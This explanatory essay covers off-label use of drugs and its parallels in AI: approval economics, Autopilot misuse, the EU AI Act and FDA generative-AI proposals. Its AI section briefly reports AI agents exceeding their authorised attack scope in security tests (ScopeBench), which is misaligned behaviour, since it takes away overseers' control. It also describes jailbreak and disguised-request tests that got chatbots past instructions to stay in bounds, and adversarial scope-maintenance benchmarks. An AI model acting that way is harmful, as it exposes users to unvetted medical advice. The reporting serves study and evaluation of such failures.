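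The formula also omits the risk that a trial will ruin the product. *The Problem of New Uses* (Eisenberg 2005) gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that earned Merck $2.5 billion a year. Merck's trial of the drug for preventing colon polyps showed that it raised the risk of serious heart problems. The company withdrew the drug, and its market value fell by $26.8 billion. An FDA scientist estimated that doctors could have prevented about 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003 by prescribing other drugs. The trial was disastrous for Merck even though it was very valuable to patients. If a trial has a 5% chance of destroying a business worth $2 billion, that risk adds $100 million to C.

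### What happened when the expected penalty fell

The *Caronia* ruling of December 2012 offers a test of the model because it lowered E by making penalties for truthful promotion less likely. If the model is right, companies should have become less likely to seek approval for added uses after the ruling. First approvals should not have changed, since a company cannot sell a new drug without one.

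Dubois and colleagues used a commercial database of drug companies' research projects to follow uses that reached phase 3 trials between 2000 and early 2019. They compared the rates at which added uses and first uses won approval before and after the ruling. In models with few adjustments, the rate for added uses fell by 19% to 31% relative to first uses, though some of these estimates could be due to chance. In models that adjusted for patent life, competition, deaths from the disease and other factors, the relative fall was 41% to 51%.

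The raw counts show almost no change. The average drug had 0.49 added uses approved in 2000–2012 and 0.47 in 2013–2018, while added uses rose slightly as a share of all approvals, from 25% to 27%. The effect appears only in the statistical comparison with first uses, so its estimated size depends heavily on how suitable that comparison is. The ruling also bound courts in only three states, although companies elsewhere probably noticed it. The study is moderate evidence that weaker penalties reduce applications, but weak evidence of how much they reduce them.

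Dubois and colleagues found no significant effect from France's scheme for temporarily recommending off-label uses. They suggest that companies did not expect doctors to change what they prescribed, which in the model means that L stayed about the same.

### Bevacizumab and the missing application

The choice depends on who is making it, as with bevacizumab (Avastin), a cancer drug that eye doctors inject for wet macular degeneration. Its maker, Genentech, also sold ranibizumab, an approved eye drug, at about forty times the price per dose. Approval of bevacizumab for the eye would have drawn patients away from ranibizumab, so V was probably negative for Genentech, and an application would not have been worthwhile even if the trials had been free.

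Patients and insurers stood to save a lot of money by using Avastin, the cheaper drug, but they could already get it off-label and had no product of their own to submit for approval. The CATT trial gave doctors good evidence that the two drugs had equivalent effects on eyesight, but it did not change Avastin's label.

A newcomer, Outlook Therapeutics, eventually applied for approval of a version of bevacizumab it had developed specifically for the eye. Outlook had no approved cancer drug for doctors to use off-label, so L was zero: without approval, it could sell nothing in the United States.

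Approval was still hard to get. On 31 December 2025 the FDA turned down a resubmitted application, as Outlook Therapeutics (2025) announced. The agency accepted that one well-controlled trial had shown the drug to work but wanted confirmatory evidence. According to the company, the agency did not specify what kind it would accept. By then doctors had been giving patients bevacizumab for about two decades.

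The FDA approved the product, Lytenava, on 24 July 2026. Outlook Therapeutics (2026) expects twelve years of market exclusivity and planned to begin US supply before the end of the year. It describes Lytenava as an improvement on the repackaged Avastin that doctors have relied on. That is a seller's judgment, although the FDA does oversee how the company makes the approved product for the eye. Injecting Avastin into the eye remains off-label. Outlook has to recover the cost of its trials, so it will presumably charge well above the price of off-label Avastin.

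### Niche-busters

A company that has no approval yet can also choose which use to test first. *Orphan drug* (Sharma, Jacob and colleagues, 2010) uses the term *niche buster* for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, as a business model for companies whose best-selling drugs are losing patent protection. In the more specific version that matters here, the company wins approval for a small group of patients and then sells the drug broadly.

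Suppose the small group is worth $50 million and testing the drug in it costs $30 million. The wider uses are worth $500 million and cost $100 million to test, as before, and L is 0.9. The company can then expect:

approval for the small group only: 50 − 30 + (0.9 × 500) = $470 million

approval for everything: 50 + 500 − 30 − 100 = $420 million

The narrow approval would earn $20 million from its own market. The other $450 million comes from patients the trials did not cover. If L were 0.5, the narrow approval would bring in $270 million, and the company would do better to test everything.

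American law also subsidizes starting with a narrow approval. Under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a company developing a drug for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people can get tax credits for its trials and seven years of exclusive rights to sell the drug for that disease. It also avoids the FDA's application fee, which exceeded $3 million in 2022 for applications that required clinical data, according to *Advanced Regenerative Medicines for Rare Diseases*.

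Kao reviews two studies by Wesley Yin of how companies responded to the Act. The first found that the Act increased the annual flow of new trials for established rare diseases by 69%. The second found that half of the research response came from companies dividing common diseases into subgroups small enough to qualify. Kao infers that the Act may have increased off-label use, because patients with the same disease but outside the subgroup were not covered by the approval.

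That inference is reasonable, but Yin's finding is about which patients companies chose to study, not what doctors later prescribed. A subgroup can also be medically genuine, as when a drug works only in patients with a particular mutation. And heavy off-label use does not show that a company planned it. For example, use of factor VIIa spread beyond haemophilia largely because doctors expected it to stop other kinds of bleeding.

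### Tabarrok and Eisenberg on the value of approval

In *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000), the economist Alexander Tabarrok argues that off-label use shows the FDA demands too much evidence before a drug goes on sale. He finds it inconsistent that a company must prove a new drug works for its first use, while doctors may then prescribe it for other uses without any such proof. If the medical profession can judge the later uses without the FDA, he argues, it could judge the first one too.

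Part of his evidence is a study which found that a leading drug reference recognised new uses an average of two and a half years before the FDA approved them. Doctors can also discover uses that nobody set out to test. After the FDA approved propranolol for irregular heartbeat, doctors noticed that it also relieved angina in patients who had both conditions. They then found that it prevented migraines, and the FDA approved that use in 1979 after years of off-label prescribing.

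Tabarrok also argues that the FDA is biased towards caution, because officials face hearings and headlines if they approve a drug that kills people, but when they delay a drug that would have saved people, the victims' families never find out. Doctors and patients suffer the consequences of both kinds of mistake, so he expects them to weigh the risks better. He concludes that off-label prescribing greatly reduces the harm from withholding good treatments and only slightly increases the harm from bad ones.

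He is probably right about speed, but the claim that bad treatments add only slight harm is less certain. He wrote before the Quebec study found more side effects from poorly supported off-label use, and before trials of factor VIIa showed dangerous clots and no reduction in deaths. Off-label use is also a poor guide to what medicine would look like without the FDA, because every drug used off-label has already passed the agency's tests for at least one use. A doctor who tries propranolol for migraine can draw on what the original trials showed about doses and side effects.

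This may be why doctors accept the inconsistency. Klein and Tabarrok (2008), in *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue against FDA Efficacy Requirements?*, surveyed doctors and found that almost all opposed requiring proof of effectiveness for off-label uses, yet most wanted to keep the requirement for a drug's first use. Klein and Tabarrok ask whether this is status quo bias, but a doctor could consistently want one thorough set of trials for every drug and freedom to extrapolate from them.

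Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor, sees the requirement mainly as a way to get companies to produce evidence. A trial that finds a drug useless benefits patients, insurers and rival companies, but not the company that paid for it. In her 2005 article, she argues that the FDA gets trials done most effectively by demanding them before a drug can go on sale, and that lawful off-label sales then weaken the incentive to run more. In *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007), she adds that keeping products off the market and limiting marketing claims until trials are complete make more sense as ways to produce evidence than as safety measures. She criticises the secrecy of trial data and other parts of the system on the same grounds.

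The Petrie-Flom Center's *How the FDA Produces Knowledge and Is Not So Weird* (2017) similarly describes approval as the solution to a collective action problem. Everyone benefits from knowing whether a drug works, but each company would prefer that someone else pay to find out.

Supporters of Tabarrok's view accept that drugs need testing. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* argues for a voluntary, competitive system instead of a compulsory one. The compulsory system certainly has drawbacks. Kao describes a 1973 study by Sam Peltzman, which estimated that the 1962 effectiveness requirement cut the flow of new drugs by more than 60%. Later researchers thought this estimate was too high, because other causes were also slowing drug development. One group found that new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which did not require tests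 of effectiveness until 1971. Much of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the 1962 requirement.

Kao also points out that expensive trials can leave doctors with less evidence. If approval costs too much, a company may run no trials of a new use, or only small studies that encourage off-label sales but could never support an application. As a compromise, Abbott and Ayres (2014) propose in *Evidence and Extrapolation* that labels sort uses into several tiers, which regulators and courts could treat differently when deciding on payment and liability.

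### Generic drugs

Companies that make generic drugs often have little financial reason to test them for wider uses. Suppose ten companies make the same off-patent drug and share its sales equally. One of them spends $100 million on trials that open up wider uses worth $500 million. Doctors prescribe the drug by its chemical name and pharmacies fill the prescriptions with any company's version, so the company that ran the trials earns only about a tenth of that, or $50 million. It loses money even if L is zero. E is also likely to be close to zero, because a generic company has little reason to promote a drug when nine rivals would share the extra sales.

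Legal protection for the new use does not solve this. The FDA offers three years of exclusivity for a newly approved use, but as Eisenberg explains, rivals can still sell the drug for its old uses, and doctors can prescribe the rivals' versions for the new use. Congress rewards paediatric studies by extending protection for the whole product, but this does not help once that protection has expired. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *The FDA's Approach to Off-Label Communications*, which opposes the limits on what companies may tell doctors, also accepts that seeking approval may not be economical for an off-patent drug.

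One result from Dubois and colleagues seems to conflict with this. Compared with first uses, added uses gained approval faster when the drug had no patent time left than when it had more than ten years. The researchers suggest that companies were trying to extend their exclusivity. But the data cover only uses that a company had already taken into phase 3 trials, so they exclude the many generics that nobody was testing.

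Tabarrok acknowledges that often no one searches on a large scale for new uses of older drugs, and that doctors have to find them by experiment. His account explains how doctors might judge the evidence, but not who would pay for a trial large enough to test a new use conclusively. Eisenberg's mechanism does not produce that trial either, because a generic company loses almost nothing by not seeking approval.

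In practice, the evidence has tended to come from people who weren't selling the drug. A public agency paid for CATT, and the RECOVERY investigators, not a steroid manufacturer, showed that dexamethasone saves lives in severe COVID-19. Once such trials exist, C can be much lower. Tabarrok quotes an FDA official who said in 1996 that the agency could approve some off-label uses if a company simply compiled the published studies and submitted them. Even then, a company has to prepare the application, and a generic manufacturer that did so would share the benefit with all its rivals.

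## Tests and field reports: AI systems used outside their assured purposes

An AI developer can try to limit a system's use by telling it in plain English what not to do. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this method on two language models. They instructed the models not to act as medical devices, then asked them for help with medical emergencies. One model gave a specific diagnosis or treatment every time, and the other did so about half the time.

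### Two models with instructions to stay in bounds

*Clinical decision support* is software that helps a clinician decide what to do about a patient. Under FDA guidance, it counts as a medical device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, does not show the basis for its recommendations, or is meant for emergencies, when a clinician has no time to check that basis. When the study came out, the FDA had not authorised any language model for clinical decision support.

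The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. In a prompt at the start of each conversation, they told the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. It could offer recommendations to a health professional, but it must not replace or direct that professional's judgment. The prompt's example of a breach was a specific treatment directive in a severe, sudden illness.

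Three requests followed:

1. The user asked for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient.
2. The user asked for help with an emergency. The five scenarios were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke and opioid overdose.
3. The user pleaded for help as an intern who did not know what to do. The researchers had chosen this plea in advance as a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get a model past its restrictions.

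The team ran every scenario five times on each model, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the test with a longer prompt containing 48 examples of device and non-device advice, copied from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of responses that amounted to device-like advice.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
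|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The 48 examples made no difference to the overall rates in emergencies, and users did not need the jailbreak to get device-like advice. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from 25 responses to only five scenarios.

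The zeros for Llama-3 are based only on its final answers. With the short prompt, it first displayed device-like preventive advice in one of five family medicine responses and three of five psychiatry responses, then replaced the text with an apology. A separate filter may have checked the answer after the model began writing it.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. This seems broadly right for GPT-4, which recommended epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone to reverse an opioid overdose. A model that strictly followed the prompt would have withheld that advice. But the paper's table of examples lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does nothing for an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

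Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics for sepsis, was also suitable only for trained staff, and the models had no way to check who was asking.

The team's 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, described such output as a violation of FDA requirements. The published version calls it "device-like" and notes that the guidance is not binding. The change makes sense because a product's legal status depends on what its seller intends, and both companies offered general-purpose models. The experiment does show that written instructions failed to confine these two models. The researchers acknowledge that other ways of prompting might have worked better, and they did not compare prompts with other technical barriers.

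They also make the comparison with medicine themselves. They point out that the FDA authorises a device for a particular indication, but people can ask a language model about almost anything, and even a correct answer could be "off label".

These percentages are failure rates, which are different from leakage. The researchers chose every emergency request to fall outside the limit, whereas leakage also depends on how often real users make such requests. Let a be the share of requests that fall outside the assured uses, and f the share of those that the system answers anyway. If the system answers every request inside the limit, then

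leakage = (a × f) ÷ (1 − a + a × f)

If 20% of requests are outside the assured uses, Llama-3's failure rate of 52% would put leakage, the share of answered requests that are outside those uses, at about 11.5%. GPT-4's failure rate of 100% would put it at 20%, the same as with no limit.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are old by the field's standards, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. The closest later test is *OffTopicEval* (2025), which was not specifically about medicine. It set policies for 21 single-purpose assistants, ran each one on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and measured how often the assistants refused requests outside their purpose while still answering those within it.

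Some of the requests outside the assistant's purpose were direct, while others were disguised in wording that resembled its normal work. For example, a user might ask a travel-booking assistant for a drug dose as though it were a detail of the itinerary. The models often failed to refuse the disguised requests. This supports the earlier result with many more models and purposes, though most leading commercial systems are not open-weight and may behave differently.

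Medical studies of newer models have tended to test whether the answers are correct. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4 on treatment decisions, using the records of patients with hip impingement. GPT-5 was the most accurate. The study required treatment decisions, so there was no reason to test whether an instruction could stop a model from giving one.

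*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* tested models on drug questions in oral surgery. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to the maximum, while ChatGPT 5.3 did much worse on open-ended questions. This ranking reversed the order found in earlier tests, so a result for one version of a model may be a poor guide to the next. The failure rates of GPT-4 and Llama-3 may likewise not apply to newer models, which may follow instructions better, although accuracy scores cannot show whether they do.

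### Disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

Another simple use limit is a warning in the answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include one. They collected 500 questions from common internet searches, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

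Between February and April 2025, the researchers asked each language model every question three times and submitted every image three times to each model that can interpret images. A disclaimer counted only if the model explicitly stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. The table lists each model under the year the study assigned to it, although the researchers collected all the answers in 2025.

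| Year of model | Models tested on the questions | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Several from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model in the baseline, included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers in any category.

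The paper reports that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but its own figures for individual models do not support the 2025 figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging those with the near-zero rates of the other three 2025 models gives about 10%. The decline for images is therefore probably real but much smaller than reported.

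Successive versions of one model give a cleaner comparison. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o included a disclaimer in its responses to 11.7% of mammograms. The figure fell to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version.

Commercial pressure could explain this pattern. Repeated warnings make a chatbot more tiresome to use, and a company that keeps them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models may favour fluent conversation and user engagement over warnings. But they could not see how the companies had trained the models, which they say limits what they can conclude about the cause.

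Companies may also have thought warnings less necessary as the models improved. Across the image tests, models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. The warnings may instead have disappeared as a side effect of training for a different style of answer. The team tested the models through the developer interface, so it would have missed any notice that a company displayed on its own website or app.

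Gemini's results show that competition did not force every company to drop warnings on images. Still, the study is moderate evidence that a warning is unlikely to last if the seller can remove it at will. A drug company cannot quietly delete a boxed warning to match a rival's product that has none. The study did not test whether disclaimers change what users do, so removing them may have had little effect on behaviour.

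### Chatbots in ordinary medical use

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health-related answers, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards*. The figure comes from the company that sells ChatGPT, and it combines questions a health encyclopaedia could answer, such as what a blood test measures, with requests for clinical decisions, such as whether to stop taking warfarin.

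RISE reports that clinicians and other health care staff also use general chatbots for quick medical information, but the 40 million figure does not show how many users are clinicians. Because it counts people, it also does not show what share of ChatGPT's use concerns health. For prescription drugs, surveys of doctors made it possible to estimate leakage at about a fifth, but there is no comparable estimate for general chatbots.

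Whether a health question falls outside a chatbot's assured uses depends partly on the product. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models come with statements against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. These statements resemble the "not for human consumption" label on the incense sold in Duluth, although a chatbot has many ordinary uses and the incense had few.

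OpenAI also has a separate product for health, ChatGPT Health. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that its intended use includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people for care, and that it has no real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes. They call it an unregulated medical device and want the FDA to intervene. They do not measure how people use the product, but their argument points to a practical difficulty in limiting its use, since someone who comes for one kind of advice can easily ask for another.

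ECRI, the patient safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the most significant health technology hazard of 2026 in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. It explains in *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026* that these chatbots are not designed or regulated for health care.

The chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor medical supplies and invented body parts, according to Today's Medical Developments' *Chatbot caution*. ECRI deliberately tested only common general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out those built for health, including ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking therefore does not compare general-purpose chatbots with those built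 for medicine.

Blum reports in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard* that ECRI compiles the list from surveys of its members, published research, laboratory tests and investigations of incidents. The list is an expert judgment about priorities, not an estimate of how many patients chatbots have harmed. Like the first report of heart valve damage from fen-phen, the examples show that something can go wrong but not how often. An estimate like the one from Quebec would need a record of what people asked, what they did with the answer and what happened to them, and a suitable comparison group.

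The most serious reported harms are in mental health. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) describe people using language models much as they would a therapist, without regulatory oversight, and refer to documented harms that include suicides. They argue that a chatbot that functions like a therapist should count as a medical device. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers for most mental health questions, but of the four 2025 models in the disclaimer study, only Gemini 2.0 Flash gave any, and it did so rarely.

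### AI devices that the FDA has authorised

The FDA has cleared some AI systems for a stated use, such as predicting which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. Doctors can lawfully use these systems off-label, as they can other devices. For example, a radiologist might run a child's scan through software that the FDA cleared only for adults.

Nobody appears to count how often AI devices are used outside their cleared indications. Researchers can use surveys of drug use to compare prescriptions with diagnoses, but there seems to be no national survey that links each use of an AI device to the patient and the task. In principle the data should be easier to collect than for drugs, because software can record every use. If those records included the patient's age and condition, a hospital or manufacturer could compare them with the device's cleared indications.

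By December 2025 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, and researchers found that only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*. The researchers, writing in *PLOS Digital Health*, attribute this partly to 510(k) clearance, which is based on a device's similarity to an older one. If the older device lacked good evidence, the newer one may lack it too.

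Most of these AI devices have no evidence that they improve patients' health, even in their cleared use, though they may still be accurate. A drug's approved use normally has trials showing a benefit. This difference makes any future count of off-label use of AI devices harder to interpret.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, is a better-documented case of people using an automated system outside the conditions its maker intended. It combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that, except when it works with a separate feature for city streets, Autosteer is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", which have no crossings and which vehicles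 enter and leave by ramps.

The software did not keep drivers to those roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives early findings from a close review of 191 crashes. NHTSA set aside 85 of them because of other vehicles' actions or a lack of information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor seemed to be using the system in conditions the owner's manual warns about, such as rain, ice or roads other than limited-access highways. In about half of the 106, the driver had not responded adequately to the road.

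Limiting use to controlled-access highways would not have prevented any of the sixteen crashes with emergency or road maintenance vehicles that NHTSA examined, because all of them happened on such highways. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes, as NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports. In about half, it lacked data, blamed the other vehicle, found that Autopilot was not in use, or judged the crash unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

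| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

The slippery-road crashes are the clearest cases of use outside Tesla's recommendations, and none was fatal. Some of the frontal crashes also happened on roads with cross traffic, for which Tesla did not design Autosteer. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, in which a Model Y hit a lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA did not publish a breakdown of the 467 crashes by road type, so the share that happened on roads unsuitable for Autosteer is unknown.

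Tesla monitored drivers mainly by checking that their hands were on the wheel. In 37 of the 43 crashes with enough data for the 2022 review, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. These drivers satisfied the check without paying enough attention to avoid the crash. The fentanyl programme had a similar weakness, since a doctor could sign the form truthfully and still prescribe to the wrong patient.

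NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that had few limits on when it could operate. It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas other manufacturers used words such as "assist". A product's name can therefore encourage use that goes against the warnings in its manual.

In 2022 the agency wrote that a vehicle can be defective even when the driver misuses it, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. This is stricter than the FDA's rule on intended use, under which a company generally does not have to act merely because it knows about off-label use.

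#### The recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the cars with Autosteer that it had sold in the United States, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla sent the cars an over-the-air software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

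Consumer Reports tested an updated car in early 2024. Quartz reported that the car neither limited Autopilot nor warned the driver to pay attention when the cabin camera was covered and the driver had one hand resting on the wheel.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

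By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A software company can deliver a new control to nearly every product in use, which a drug company cannot do with capsules it has already sold. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding on whether the new control reduced misuse.

The crash counts cannot show whether the update made a difference. Tesla generally gets automatic notice of a crash only if an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A useful comparison would also need the miles driven on Autopilot, on each kind of road, before and after the update.

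Tesla's more advanced feature, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has a related problem. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, according to AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The agency is examining nine crashes in which the cameras missed hazards in fog or other poor conditions and the software did not alert the driver quickly. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. A limit of this kind works only if the system can detect when it is in conditions it cannot handle.

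AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also exceed their authorised scope without anyone asking them to. *ScopeBench* (2026) found this in computer security tests that specified which targets the agents could attack.

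## Rules and technical limits that now bound the use of AI

In the United States, a doctor who uses an AI device outside its cleared indication generally does not break federal device law. In the European Union, an organisation that uses an AI system for a new purpose can take on the legal duties of the company that built it. Developers, rather than either legal system, set many of the limits that chatbot users meet, through contracts, filters and control over who gets an account.

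### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. It places fewer on the *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is neither, so they have no duties under the Act.

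Much depends on a system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. American law has a similar idea, but the FDA can also treat a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as evidence of intent. The European definition relies on what the provider has written or said, so a well-drafted disclaimer probably counts for more in Europe.

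The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as well as those of the intended purpose. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. American drug companies, by contrast, have no general duty to study off-label uses that doctors start on their own.

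High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and marking exams. Article 25 deals with customers who turn an ordinary system to one of these uses. Suppose a software company sells an assistant for drafting letters, and a staffing agency sets it up to rank job applicants:

1. Ranking applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but drafting letters is not.
2. The agency has changed the assistant's intended purpose in a way that makes it a high-risk system.
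3. The agency therefore becomes the provider of that system. It has to manage the risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
4. The software company is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it normally has to give the agency information and technical access.
5. The software company has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its assistant into a high-risk system.

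The last step gives developers a good reason to exclude every high-risk use in writing. The customer could then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the evidence it needs to meet them. That should discourage a careful agency from ranking applicants with the assistant, but a careless one may not realise that its legal position has changed. The Act also sets no clear threshold for changing a system's purpose. An agency that builds a ranking tool has changed it much more clearly than a recruiter who pastes one CV into a chatbot.

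Article 26 more directly requires deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. A clinic would appear to breach this duty if it routinely used a high-risk system on children when the instructions limited it to adults. In the United States, section 396 protects a clinician who makes the same choice with a lawfully sold device. European fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

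The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. There is therefore no record of how Article 25 works in practice. A regulator would also still have to find out that the agency was ranking applicants.

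The Act's bans have applied to both sellers and professional users since February 2025. They cover practices such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The amending law adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces new text, images or other material in response to open-ended requests. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, covers medical devices that contain it. The paper is not policy, and the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal authority. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500.

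FDA approval for stated uses assumes that a product's uses can be defined. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that intended use is harder to confine when a device accepts open-ended questions, performs several tasks and changes with each software update. For example, a conversation may start with general information about chest pain and end with an instruction to go to hospital. The agency is considering whether to judge devices on realistic conversations like this as well as on single answers.

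Adding "talk to your doctor" or avoiding words such as "recommend" or "should" may not make an answer less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). If so, a company could not escape scrutiny by softening the wording of specific, personal advice.

#### Risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, in four steps:

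- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart disease.
- It directs the user towards an action, such as seeking emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Telling someone how to adjust their insulin is high, even though the device only gives advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

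The same answer could carry more risk for a patient than for a specialist, because the patient may be unable to tell that it is wrong. For devices that decide how urgently someone needs care, the FDA would count overestimates of urgency as well as underestimates, since sending everyone to the emergency department also causes harm.

The grid lets developers compare functions but sets no rule for what evidence each one needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which generative functions count as devices at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a submission from the business federation, supports the two axes but recommends that the FDA refine them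 and exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device.

#### Tests of competency

Nobody can test every question a user might ask. The FDA therefore suggests borrowing from how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without having seen every possible case. A company would first run *benchmarks*, which are standard tests done outside the clinic, and then confirm the results under realistic conditions. It would test the finished device, including its instructions, filters and user interface, because testing the underlying model alone would not show how the device behaves.

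The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarks might cover. One of them, scope maintenance, directly tests a use limit. Testers would try to get the device to act outside its purpose, using hostile prompts, emotional pressure and long conversations that gradually change the subject. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests.

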